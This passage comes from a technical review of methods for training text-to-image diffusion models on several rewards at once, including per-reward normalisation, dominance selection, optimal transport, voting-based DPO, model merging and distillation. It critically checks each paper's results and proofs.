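Here $r_{k,i}$ is image $i$'s score on reward $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the images from one prompt. A reward's effective weight is now $w_k$, whatever the reward's scale. Multi-GRPO, the method of Lyu and colleagues, and *GDPO*, by Liu and colleagues, both normalize rewards this way.

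In the earlier example of four images, the beauty scores were 0.80, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.88, and only A and B passed the object detector. With equal weights, separate normalisation gives these advantages:

| Image | Detector, normalised | Beauty, normalised | New advantage | Advantage from the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.41 | −0.41 | 0.96 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.04 |
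| D | −1 | 1.41 | 0.41 | −0.96 |

The update now makes image D, the most beautiful, more likely and image A less likely, although A shows the right objects and D doesn't. With equal weights, a typical difference in beauty now matters as much as the difference between right and wrong objects. A developer who cares more about correctness can raise the detector's weight. Once it is more than 1.41 times the weight on beauty, A's advantage becomes positive and D's becomes negative.

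However, separate normalisation also enlarges small differences, including those that are only noise. Beauty scores of 0.839, 0.840, 0.840 and 0.841 would give the same advantages as the scores in the example. If two images differ by 0.1 on PickScore, the Bradley–Terry formula gives only a 52 per cent chance that a person prefers the one with the higher score. As with a single reward, dividing by the spread of scores across a whole batch of prompts would keep such differences small while still correcting the mismatch between rewards.

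*GDPO* includes another way to set priorities when a model keeps improving an easy reward instead of a harder one. The easy reward counts only if the harder one reaches a threshold. In the example, beauty might count only for images that pass the detector, so C and D would get a beauty score of zero. The advantages would become 1.95, 2.05, −2.00 and −2.00, and D would no longer benefit from its beauty. But beauty would now barely separate A from B, because the zeros increase the spread of the beauty scores. In language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues found that conditioning the easy reward improved the priority reward more than giving the priority reward a larger weight did.

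#### Results on coloured lettering

Lyu and colleagues tested Multi-GRPO on the task where PickScore had lagged when they trained on a plain sum of OCR, colour and PickScore. The prompt set, OCR-Color-10, has 17,641 training prompts and 914 test prompts, each asking for text in one of ten colours. For the colour reward, a model that can read images answers a question such as "purple text?", and the score is the probability of "yes".

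| Method | Colour | OCR | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.814 | 0.654 | 22.24 |
| Flow-GRPO with a plain sum | 0.947 | 0.943 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO | 0.952 | 0.938 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO with larger advantages | 0.984 | 0.955 | 23.78 |

Multi-GRPO tripled the gain in PickScore, from 0.35 to 1.07, and left the other two rewards almost unchanged. Separate normalisation accounts for only part of this, because the method also changes how the model generates its training images. The images in a group share their first denoising steps and then branch, so the algorithm can score an early step by averaging the scores of all the images that came from it. Branching alone generally improved all three rewards, but PickScore only slightly. Most of the PickScore gain came when Lyu and colleagues added separate normalisation.

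The variant in the last row of the table leaves out a step in standard Multi-GRPO, which divides the summed advantages by the number of rewards, here three. Without this division, every advantage is three times as large, so the balance between the rewards stays the same, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model is weaker in comparison. That change alone added 0.47 to PickScore, which supports the suspicion that the drift penalty holds PickScore back in joint training.

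Larger updates can't explain why standard Multi-GRPO did better than the plain sum. Dividing the plain sum by its standard deviation gives advantages with a standard deviation of 1. If the three rewards are unrelated, averaging their normalised scores gives advantages with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so Multi-GRPO gained more on PickScore with smaller advantages. However, all the scores in the table come from rewards used in training, so they don't show whether other qualities suffered.

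#### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues tested *GDPO* only on language models. After normalising each reward separately, their method normalises the summed advantages again over the whole batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Training sometimes failed to converge without this second step. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was up to 6.3 per cent higher than with GRPO for one model and up to 2.3 per cent higher for another. More answers also stayed within the length limit.

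A later comparison by another group found smaller effects. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to call software tools, with either two or three rewards. Compared with GRPO, *GDPO* raised the share of correct answers by 0.5, 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points in three of the four settings and lowered it by 1.8 points in the fourth. The test had 597 questions, so each share has a standard error of about 2 points, and these differences could all be due to chance.

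### Selecting images by dominance

Comparing images by dominance requires no weights or scales. In the four-image example, B dominates A because both pass the detector and B is more beautiful. B also dominates C, which is equally beautiful but shows the wrong objects, and D dominates C. Nothing dominates B or D, so they form the front of the group. An algorithm that reinforces the front would make B and D more likely, as separate normalisation does, and would do so whatever the size of the differences.

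Parrot, a 2024 method by Seung Hyun Lee and colleagues, applied this idea to text-to-image training. According to Ba and colleagues, it selects images that dominate others on every reward and uses them for reinforcement learning, together with a network that expands the prompt. Lyu and colleagues list visual quality, fit to the prompt and human preference among Parrot's rewards.

Selection by dominance has two weaknesses. First, an image can reach the front by excelling on one reward while failing another, as D does with its wrong objects. Second, dominance becomes rare as the number of rewards grows. If the rewards are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two images dominates the other is one in two with two rewards but only one in eight with four, so most comparisons then give the algorithm nothing to learn from.

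*GPDPO* uses dominance to recover information that an older method, GD²PO, discards. GD²PO ignores any response that is above average on one reward and below average on another, so it would ignore A and D among the four images. *GPDPO* finds the dominance pairs that include an ignored response, which here are B over A and D over C. It then adds a term to the training objective that makes A less likely relative to B, and D more likely relative to C.

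Xu and colleagues tested the method on tool calls, not images. They found that 87 to 88 per cent of the ignored responses dominated or were dominated by at least one other response in their group. In all four comparisons, models trained with *GPDPO* got 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points more questions right than those trained with GD²PO, but each comparison rests on one training run and each difference could be due to chance. When they ranked pairs by the sum of the rewards instead of by dominance, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 61.8 per cent, slightly below GD²PO, so adding pairs was not enough by itself to improve accuracy.

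### Optimal transport to each prompt's front

Ba and colleagues combine dominance with a target for each prompt. The best possible scores may differ greatly between a crowded street scene and a plain portrait, so before training begins, the method estimates what the model can achieve on each prompt. It generates 50 images per prompt, scores them on all the rewards and keeps those that no other image dominates. The scores of the remaining images form the prompt's front. For 5,000 prompts, this took two hours, about 12 per cent of the training time.

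During training, the model generates new images for the prompt, and the method picks out those that the front dominates. Optimal transport then decides which point on the front each of these images should move towards. If image $j$ has scores $\mathbf{R}_j$ and front point $m$ has scores $\mathbf{F}_m$, the method looks for the shares $\gamma_{jm}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j,m} \gamma_{jm}\,\lVert \mathbf{R}_j - \mathbf{F}_m \rVert^2 ,$$

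where every image and every front point must receive its fixed share of the total.

Suppose two images score (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1), and the front points are (0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.4). The squared distance from the first image to the first point is $0.3^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.34$, and to the second point it is $0.7^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.50$. For the second image, the two values are swapped. The plan with the smallest total squared distance sends each image to the point that is strong on the same reward, so neither image has to trade one quality for the other. The method also adds a term that spreads each image's share slightly across the points, which makes the plan quick to compute.

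Ba and colleagues use the transport cost as the training loss. They pass its gradient back through the reward models and the last two denoising steps instead of using GRPO. This requires rewards with usable gradients, so a count of wrong letters can't be one of them.

As written, the cost also uses raw scores, so ICT would account for almost all of the distance and HP for almost none. But HP improved a lot in practice, which suggests that the training code rescales the scores.

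#### Removing weak rewards

Training begins with four rewards. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, compares new pictures with examples of the damage each reward tends to cause. Its judgements matched those of human experts on 90.5 per cent of 200 test samples. If it finds damage, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

At step 200, GPT-4o reported oversaturated colours and vertical stripes, so training went back to step 100 and continued without HPS. At step 600, after fine detail had begun to break up, training went back to step 500 and continued without CLIP, leaving only ICT and HP. From step 800, training was online: the targets for each image were newly generated images that dominated it, so the targets could move beyond the front that the original model produced.

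#### How much did it help?

The next table compares the result with the best specialist and one weighted sum. The first four columns give the percentage of images that beat the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on each reward. The remaining columns give the percentage that beat it, or lost to it, on several rewards at once.

| Method | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Won on ICT and HP | Won on all four | Lost on all four |
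|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP specialist | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum (2:3:2:3) | 50.8 | 56.4 | 46.5 | 86.0 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Optimal transport | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

Optimal transport improved 47.98 per cent of images on both ICT and HP, about 12 points more than the HP specialist. It improved only 17.10 per cent on all four rewards, a lead of 3.4 points. Both leads are too large to come from the choice of test images alone.

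Optimal transport leads the HP specialist on ICT and HP together because its wins on the two rewards fall on the same images more often, not because its win rates on the separate rewards are better overall. If wins on the two rewards were independent, the specialist's win rates would produce a joint rate of 47 per cent. The actual rate was 36 per cent, so its gains on one reward tended to come with losses on the other. For optimal transport, the same calculation gives 48 per cent, which matches the rate Ba and colleagues observed.

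The comparison is less favourable to optimal transport than it looks. The two-reward rate measures ICT and HP, which are exactly the rewards that optimal transport was still optimising after the other two were removed, while the weighted sums optimised all four throughout. The comparison also has no weighted sum trained on ICT and HP alone, so it is hard to separate the benefit of transport from the benefit of dropping two rewards.

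A partial answer comes from versions of the method with parts left out:

| Version | Won on ICT and HP (%) | Won on all four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fronts only | 34.1 | 7.4 |
| Fixed fronts and removal of weak rewards | 38.5 | 14.9 |
| Full method, including online training | 48.0 | 17.1 |

Removing HPS and CLIP doubled the share of images that improved on all four rewards, including those two. Transport to fixed fronts did worse on this measure than an ordinary weighted sum until the method also removed weak rewards. Removing weak rewards therefore seems to matter at least as much as the transport.

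Ten human judges also compared pictures for fidelity and appeal. They preferred optimal transport to the 2:3:2:3 weighted sum 79.6 per cent of the time, to the original model 76.3 per cent and to the HP specialist 61.3 per cent. The study used 300 prompts, but all seven published percentages match whole-number multiples of 1/93, which suggests 93 verdicts per comparison. If so, optimal transport would have beaten the HP specialist 57 to 36, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The weighted sum was a weak baseline, and the lead over the HP specialist, the best single-reward model, is much less certain.

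#### Does a global target cause reward hacking?

Ba and colleagues argue that earlier methods invite reward hacking because they push every prompt towards the same target. They write the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x) ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that stands for the highest possible total reward. If some prompts can't reach $C$ with acceptable images, they argue, training will push those prompts into unacceptable ones.

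But the constant has no effect on training. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\sum_k w_k \nabla_\theta R_k ,$$

which doesn't contain $C$. The updates are the same whether $C$ is 1, 1,000 or a different number for every prompt. This loss always rewards a higher score, and training would push past the best acceptable image even if $C$ were set below it.

The proof in the paper's appendix assumes the missing step. It defines an image as hacked if one of its rewards exceeds the best score of any acceptable image and people rate it below the worst acceptable image. It then assumes that pushing the total reward past the acceptable maximum produces an image that meets both conditions. An image with a higher total than any acceptable one can't be acceptable, but the mathematics doesn't show that people would rate it so badly. That has to come from the flaws of the reward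 models.

A target matters when the loss is squared, because the gradient of $(C - R)^2$ is $-2(C-R)\nabla_\theta R$, which shrinks as the reward approaches $C$ and changes sign beyond it. The transport cost is also squared, so the front gives training a stopping point. This is a better argument for the method than the one about equation constants, but prompt-specific targets alone did not clearly improve results. In Ba and colleagues' two versions with such targets but no transport, 13.7 and 10.8 per cent of images won on all four rewards, compared with 12.4 to 13.4 per cent for the ordinary weighted sums.

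*Strong Reward Only* presents the same transport method with the same headline results, but its abstract attributes the success or failure of multi-reward training to the reliability of the reward models and does not mention a global target. This explanation fits the effect of removing HPS and CLIP.

### Learning from ranked pairs

A model can also learn from several rewards without online reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from existing pairs of images in which one is the winner. It makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, relative to a reference model. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the logarithms of how much more likely the current model is than the reference to produce each image, the loss is

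$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta s(\ell_1 - \ell_2)}\right) ,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the first image wins and −1 if the second does. Several rewards then have to agree on only one thing, the value of $s$. CaPO, a 2025 method, calibrates the rewards against one another before using them in this kind of training, as Ba and colleagues describe it.

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) chooses the winner of each pair of images by majority vote. HPS, CLIP, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor each count as one vote for the image with the higher score. The rewards' scales don't affect the result, because a lead of 0.001 on one reward counts as much as a lead of 10 on another. The method also replaces the reference model with the current model every 100 steps.

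The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each trained model beat its base model. DiffusionDPO, the comparison method, learns from the original human choices between the images.

| Base model and test prompts | Method | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | DiffusionDPO | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| | BalancedDPO | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
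| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | DiffusionDPO | 78 | 59 | 45 | 21 |
| | BalancedDPO | 98 | 88 | 62 | 44 |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | DiffusionDPO | 76 | 58 | 52 | 26 |
| | BalancedDPO | 96 | 94 | 76 | 66 |
| SDXL, HPD | DiffusionDPO | 78 | 55 | 38 | 14 |
| | BalancedDPO | 97 | 78 | 50 | 42 |

On SDXL, training on human choices alone greatly lowered aesthetic scores, and voting removed most of that drop. Even so, on two of the three sets of prompts, BalancedDPO's images scored below the untrained SDXL's on aesthetics more often than above them.

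These win rates also come from a lenient comparison. For each prompt, Tamboli and colleagues generated five images per model and kept the highest score on each metric. The image with the best CLIP score may not be the one with the best aesthetic score, so a model can win on all four metrics without producing a single image that wins on all four.

Is voting better than adding normalised scores? Tamboli and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the winner, again by wins over Stable Diffusion 1.5:

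| How the winner is chosen | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

Normalisation improved every score, which agrees with the Multi-GRPO results. Adding voting then improved three metrics modestly and CLIP by a large amount. The CLIP gain is hard to interpret, because a model trained on CLIP's choices alone won only 57.9 per cent of the time on CLIP, and one trained on PickScore's choices won only 43.8 per cent on PickScore. If training on a single reward doesn't reliably raise that reward, the differences between the combined versions may be due in large part to chance.

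Tamboli and colleagues argue that opposing rewards cancel out in a weighted sum, whereas a vote always gives a clear direction. With four votes this isn't quite true, because a two–two split sums to zero. By their formula, $s$ is then zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the four rewards were unrelated, this would happen for three pairs in eight.

Refreshing the reference model mattered as much as voting. With a fixed reference, the voting method's win rates fell far below those of the full method, to 63.0 per cent on HPS, 60.9 on CLIP, 47.1 on PickScore and 53.9 on aesthetics. This is a second sign, from a different kind of training, that a fixed reference can limit a model's improvement on several rewards.

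### Does fusing rewards avoid gradient conflict?

In *Self-OPD*, Zhang and colleagues claim that combining rewards before the update avoids gradient conflict. At a given denoising step, their method creates eight slightly different next steps, or branches, and completes an image from each. It compares each image's score with the score of an image completed without added noise. Training then moves the model towards the better branches and away from the worse ones.

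For text prompts, a branch's score is a weighted sum of normalised OCR, PickScore and HPS, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. For GenEval prompts, GenEval replaces OCR. Zhang and colleagues point out that the algorithm only uses this sum to rank branches and never differentiates it, so they expect the winning branch to be good on all the rewards at once.

GRPO doesn't differentiate the rewards either, and the arithmetic of the update leaves room for the same conflict. Let $\delta_k$ be the direction from the model's current prediction to branch $k$, and let $A_{m,k}$ be the branch's advantage on reward $m$, with weight $\lambda_m$. Leaving aside a common scale and some corrections, the update is

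$$\sum_k \Bigl(\sum_m \lambda_m A_{m,k}\Bigr)\delta_k = \sum_m \lambda_m \Bigl(\sum_k A_{m,k}\,\delta_k\Bigr) .$$

The left side of the equation combines the rewards before computing an update, while the right side computes a separate update for each reward and then adds them. Because the two sides are equal, rewards that pull the model in opposite directions cancel out as they do in an ordinary weighted sum.

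The winning branch can also do badly on some rewards. Suppose OCR has a weight of 3 and two preference rewards have a weight of 1 each. A branch that is 2 standard deviations above average on OCR and 1 below on both preference rewards scores $6 - 1 - 1 = 4$, while a branch that is 0.7 above average on all three rewards scores only 3.5. Self-OPD has two corrections, separate from the fusion itself, that may well limit such trade-offs. It rejects branches that fall far below the noise-free image on any reward, and it weakens the push away from a bad branch when that branch points in nearly the same direction as the best one.

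Fusion differs from methods in which each prompt has only one reward or one teacher. A model that learns lettering from an OCR reward alone is not rewarded for making its signs attractive. Zhang and colleagues compared their joint model, Self-OPD, with DiffusionOPD, which sends each prompt to a specialist for one task. On the GenEval and OCR prompts, Self-OPD had the higher PickScore, 23.87 against 22.72, so scoring every image on several rewards improved the look of images made for the technical tasks. On a separate set of general prompts, DiffusionOPD led by 23.95 to 23.39.

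### A joint run with a low cost

The same comparison includes a joint run of DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adds noise to finished images and trains on the result, instead of treating each denoising step as a decision. This run reached 0.889 on GenEval, 0.923 on OCR and 23.18 on PickScore, starting from 0.522, 0.583 and 22.41. Zhang and colleagues did not train DiffusionNFT specialists, but their paper has specialists from two other algorithms on the same base model:

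| Retained gain of the DiffusionNFT joint run | GenEval | OCR | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with Flow-GRPO specialists | 97% | 99% | 66% |
| Compared with Self-OPD specialists | 85% | 87% | 37% |

Joint training kept almost all of the Flow-GRPO specialists' gains on GenEval and OCR, and about two thirds of their gain on PickScore. Chen and colleagues' MORL-D kept only 18 per cent of the PickScore gain on the same base model. Measured against the stronger Self-OPD specialists, however, the joint run kept little more than a third of the PickScore gain. A different algorithm can therefore avoid most of the loss seen in the worst joint runs, but PickScore still falls further short of the specialists' results than GenEval or OCR does.

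## Does it help to train one model per reward and merge them?

A developer can also avoid joint training by training a separate specialist model on each reward and then combining the specialists into one model. Other rewards then can't limit a specialist's progress while it trains. The developer can combine the specialists by averaging their parameters or by distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate them.

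### Averaging specialists that share a starting point

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a simple recipe for averaging. Several copies of one pretrained model each train on a different reward. If the copy for reward $i$ ends up with parameters $\theta_i$, the merged model has the parameters

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i , \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1 .$$

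The developer picks the shares $\lambda_i$ after training, by testing several mixtures, so the method needs only one training run per reward.

It isn't obvious that averaging should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. It generally fails for networks trained from scratch. But fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short way from their common starting point $\theta_0$, and over short distances the output changes almost in proportion. If $\delta_i$ is the change that specialist $i$ made and $v$ is the network's prediction, then

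$$v\Bigl(\theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\delta_i\Bigr) \approx v(\theta_0) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla v \cdot \delta_i \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, v(\theta_0 + \delta_i) .$$

The merged model therefore predicts roughly the average of the specialists' predictions at each denoising step. This approximation gets worse as training moves the specialists further from their starting weights.

Rame and colleagues rely on a condition called linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$, the merged model should score at least the average of the specialists' scores:

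$$R_k\Bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Bigr) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i) .$$

They treat this as a working hypothesis and prove only that it approximately holds in a simplified case with quadratic rewards. The condition is also weak. If one of three specialists gains 1.5 points on PickScore and the other two gain nothing, an equal average of the three models meets the condition with a gain of just 0.5.

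Their image experiment used a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic rewards: *ava*, from a dataset of the same name, and *cafe*, from a mix of real-life and manga images. The researchers generated 10,000 images. For each reward, they discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the rest, giving more weight to images with higher scores. Mixtures of these two specialists scored better than a model trained on both rewards together. A mixture with a 10 or 20 per cent share for the *cafe* specialist also beat the *ava* specialist on both rewards.

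Those two rewards were unlikely to conflict, since both measure beauty and training on *ava* also raised the *cafe* score. The same paper includes a harder case, in which a model locates objects in images. Training on small objects made the model worse at large ones. An equal average of the models specialized for small, medium and large objects only restored the original performance.

### One merge dilutes each specialist

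Chen and colleagues tested a single equal merge of their GenEval, PickScore and OCR specialists. Their scores allow a check of the condition above:

| Base model | | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Average of the three specialists' scores | 0.79 | 22.34 | 0.768 |
| | Score of the merged model | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Average of the three specialists' scores | 0.76 | 22.54 | 0.795 |
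| | Score of the merged model | 0.77 | 22.50 | 0.868 |

The merged models matched or beat the average on GenEval and OCR and fell slightly below it on PickScore, by margins that could be due to chance. Averaging did about what Rame and colleagues expected, but the merged models still scored far below the specialists. On Stable Diffusion, the merged model kept 44 per cent of the specialist's gain on GenEval, 31 per cent on PickScore and 61 per cent on OCR. The PickScore figure is close to a third because the PickScore specialist supplied a third of the mixture and the other two specialists added almost nothing.

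### Merging again and again

Chen and colleagues' method, MapReduce LoRA, repeats the merge. In each round, it trains a separate LoRA on each reward, starting from the same base model. It then averages these LoRAs, adds the average permanently to the base model's weights and resets the LoRAs to zero. The merged model becomes the starting point and the reference model for the next round. By default, the method runs four rounds and weights every reward equally.

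The next table shows the scores after each merge, with retained gains in brackets.

| Base model | Merges | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1 | 0.79 (44%) | 22.276 (31%) | 0.805 (61%) |
| | 2 | 0.84 (64%) | 22.436 (41%) | 0.871 (81%) |
| | 3 | 0.88 (80%) | 22.554 (49%) | 0.908 (92%) |
| | 4 | 0.90 (88%) | 22.552 (49%) | 0.923 (97%) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1 | 0.77 (43%) | 22.503 (32%) | 0.868 (74%) |
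| | 2 | 0.84 (74%) | 22.619 (39%) | 0.926 (89%) |
| | 3 | 0.88 (91%) | 22.740 (47%) | 0.941 (92%) |
| | 4 | 0.89 (96%) | 22.951 (61%) | 0.957 (96%) |

Repeated merging recovered nearly all of the gain on GenEval and OCR and about half or more on PickScore. On Stable Diffusion, PickScore stopped improving after the third merge, though it was still rising on FLUX.1-dev. (The larger Stable Diffusion gains in the paper's abstract also depend on special tokens added to the prompt.)

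Part of the PickScore shortfall comes from weighting the models equally. After three merges on FLUX.1-dev, Chen and colleagues also tried a mixture with 60 per cent for PickScore and 20 per cent for each of the others. It retained 82 per cent of the PickScore gain, 87 per cent of the GenEval gain and 92 per cent of the OCR gain. On Stable Diffusion, the same mixture retained 69, 68 and 86 per cent. It lost some of the GenEval and OCR gains there, so a trade-off remained, but it was much milder than in the joint runs.

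Merging also did well on most held-out metrics. On Stable Diffusion, the final merged model beat the base model on VQAScore, MPS and VILA. On FLUX.1-dev, its MPS score of 12.95 was higher than that of any specialist. It kept most of the PickScore specialist's gain in PickScore, but its VILA score fell by only 0.06, compared with 1.1 for that specialist. Merging seems to have removed most of what lowered the specialist's VILA score.

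#### Averaging a LoRA

Because a LoRA changes the weights by a product, $BA$, averaging the products of two LoRAs gives a different result from averaging the factors first:

$$\tfrac12\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2\right) \neq \tfrac14\left(B_1 + B_2\right)\left(A_1 + A_2\right) .$$

Suppose each factor is a single number, with $B_1 = A_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = A_2 = -1$. Both LoRAs raise the weight by 1, so the average change should be 1. But averaging the factors separately gives 0 for both, so the merged LoRA leaves the weight unchanged.

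*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* merged two Arena-RM runs by stacking their factors into one LoRA of twice the rank, which reproduces the average of the products exactly. For two checkpoints from the same run, it averaged the factors instead. Factor averaging is less risky here because neighbouring checkpoints have similar factors, so all four products in the expansion are nearly equal.

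#### Is the benefit just extra training?

On Stable Diffusion, MapReduce LoRA took 20,200 training steps across the three rewards, 10,200 of them in the first round. The four-merge model therefore had about twice as much training as the one-merge model in the table.

Chen and colleagues also compared one, four and ten merges, keeping the total number of training steps fixed so that extra training couldn't explain any differences. Ten merges beat one by 11.8 per cent on GenEval, 1.6 per cent on PickScore and 10.7 per cent on OCR. The PickScore difference is about a fifth of the specialist's whole gain. Ten merges beat four by only 1.1, 0.6 and 0.03 per cent, so four merges gave most of the benefit.

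A looser drift penalty might explain some of them, since every merge also replaces the reference model.

The specialists in a round can train at the same time, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. If each had its own set of 32 GPUs, the number used in the experiments, the four rounds on Stable Diffusion would take the same time as 8,000 steps of a single run.

Chen and colleagues also added VQAScore and MPS to the three original rewards. After three merges, GenEval was 22 per cent above the base model, PickScore 3 per cent and OCR 44 per cent, compared with 29, 4 and 51 per cent after three merges with only the original rewards. VQAScore was 6 per cent above the base model and MPS 7 per cent. Chen and colleagues write that adding rewards brings no diminishing returns, but that reaching similar scores takes 1.66 times as many steps. This is almost exactly the ratio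 of five rewards to three, so the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of rewards.

### Does repeated merging reach the best average reward?

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that their method approaches the best possible average of the rewards,

$$F(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i(\theta) ,$$

where $f_i$ is the expected score on reward $i$. They model each specialist's training as a proximal step, which raises the reward but charges for distance from the starting point:

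$$\theta_i^k = \arg\max_\theta \Bigl(f_i(\theta) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert\theta-\theta^k\rVert^2\Bigr), \qquad \theta^{k+1} = \frac1n\sum_i \theta_i^k .$$

A larger $\eta$ lets the specialist travel further. The proof assumes that the rewards are smooth and that $F$ has a steep slope wherever it is far below its maximum $F^*$. It then states that the process can come to rest only where $F$ is flat, and that the remaining gap shrinks by a constant factor each round:

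$$\lvert F(\theta^m) - F^*\rvert \le (1 - c\eta\mu)^m\,\lvert F(\theta^0) - F^*\rvert .$$

Here $\mu$ measures the steepness of $F$, and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If this were right, enough merges would bring the model arbitrarily close to the best average.

A model with one parameter and two rewards shows that it isn't. Let

$$f_1(\theta) = -\tfrac32(\theta-1)^2, \qquad f_2(\theta) = -\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2 .$$

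The first reward is highest at 1 and the second at −1. Their average is highest where the slopes cancel, $-3(\theta-1) - (\theta+1) = 0$, which gives $\theta = 0.5$. With $\eta = 1/3$, which the proof allows, the two specialists move from $\theta^k$ to

$$\theta_1^k = \frac{1+\theta^k}{2}, \qquad \theta_2^k = \frac{3\theta^k-1}{4},$$

and the merged model is

$$\theta^{k+1} = \frac{5\theta^k+1}{8} .$$

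Starting from 0, the merged model moves to 0.125, 0.203 and 0.252 over the first three rounds, then settles at 1/3 without ever reaching 0.5. Even a model that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.4375 after one round.

The claim about where the process stops is wrong. Merging stops changing the model when the specialists' movements cancel, and each movement depends on the slope where that specialist finishes, not where it began. At $\theta = 1/3$, the specialists finish at 2/3 and 0, where the slopes are 1 and −1, so their movements cancel. But the slopes at 1/3 are 2 and −4/3, so the average reward could still rise. The starting slopes and finishing slopes cancel at the same $\theta$ only in special cases, for example when all the rewards peak at the same point.

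For any $\eta$, the resting point in this example is

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2+3\eta} .$$

Training with very short rounds (a small $\eta$) ends close to the true optimum of 0.5, while training with very long rounds ends close to 0, the plain average of the two specialists' own optima. This fits the finding that merging more often worked better on a fixed budget, although the changing reference model could also have contributed.

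The example meets all the assumptions of the proof, and the guarantee still fails. Real models may not meet those assumptions. Chen and colleagues write in their supplement that the reward surfaces can be "highly non-convex" and that merged models may lie in different basins, which makes it harder to assume that the reward rises steeply towards a single maximum.

This doesn't necessarily make the method a poor one. In the example, $F$ is −1 at the start and −0.75 at its best. One merge closes 44 per cent of that gap, and repeated merging closes 89 per cent. The resting point of 1/3 is still on the Pareto front, because every point between −1 and 1 is, but it is the best point for weights of 40 and 60 per cent instead of 50 each. With millions of parameters, the shift can differ from one direction to another, and the model may settle off the front.

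Repeated merging improved all three rewards on two base models, and these measured gains don't depend on the proof. But developers can't rely on the theorem as evidence that further merges will remove the remaining PickScore shortfall.

### Teaching one model to imitate several specialists

An equal merge applies a third of each specialist's change to every prompt. A single model could do better by behaving like the OCR specialist on prompts for signs and like the PickScore specialist on prompts for landscapes, which is what distillation trains it to do.

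Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionOPD*, use a version called on-policy distillation. The model in training, the student, generates an image from a prompt. At each half-finished version $x_t$, the specialist for that kind of prompt, now called a teacher, predicts the next step, and training moves the student's prediction $\mu_\theta$ towards the teacher's prediction $\mu_{i(c)}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,c) - \mu_{i(c)}(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}\right] .$$

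This is the same formula as GRPO's drift penalty, with a specialist in place of the reference model. "On-policy" means the half-finished images come from the student, so it learns to correct its own mistakes. The teacher gives a target at every step, whereas a reward model gives only one score for the whole image. Li, Yu and colleagues found that leaving out the random noise made training up to five times more efficient. Without the noise, they use the plain squared distance between the two predictions.

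The three teachers were all trained from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one on GenEval, one on OCR and one on an equal mix of PickScore, CLIP and HPS. The table compares the student with joint runs of two algorithms and with a "cascade", which trains one model on the tasks in turn. GRPO-Guard is a variant of Flow-GRPO designed to limit over-optimisation. The retained gains in brackets are measured from the base model with guidance.

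| Model | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | |
| Best teacher for each reward | 0.96 | 0.93 | 24.02 | 47, 33 and 86 |
| Joint GRPO-Guard | 0.89 (79%) | 0.94 (103%) | 23.12 (46%) | 130 |
| Joint DiffusionNFT | 0.95 (97%) | 0.96 (109%) | 22.59 (15%) | 128 |
| Cascade | 0.94 (94%) | 0.91 (94%) | 23.80 (87%) | about 148 |
| Distilled student | 0.96 (100%) | 0.94 (103%) | 23.99 (98%) | 97 |

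The student matched its teachers almost exactly, including on PickScore, where both joint runs fell well short. A single model can therefore achieve all three gains at these levels, so the joint runs' shortfall was not due to a limit of the model.

The saving in time is less clear. The 97 hours are 86 for the slowest teacher plus 11 for distillation, so the figure holds only if all three teachers train at once. The hours for all the teachers add up to 177, over a third more than either joint run. If every run used the same hardware, distillation gave a better model sooner but needed more computing power.

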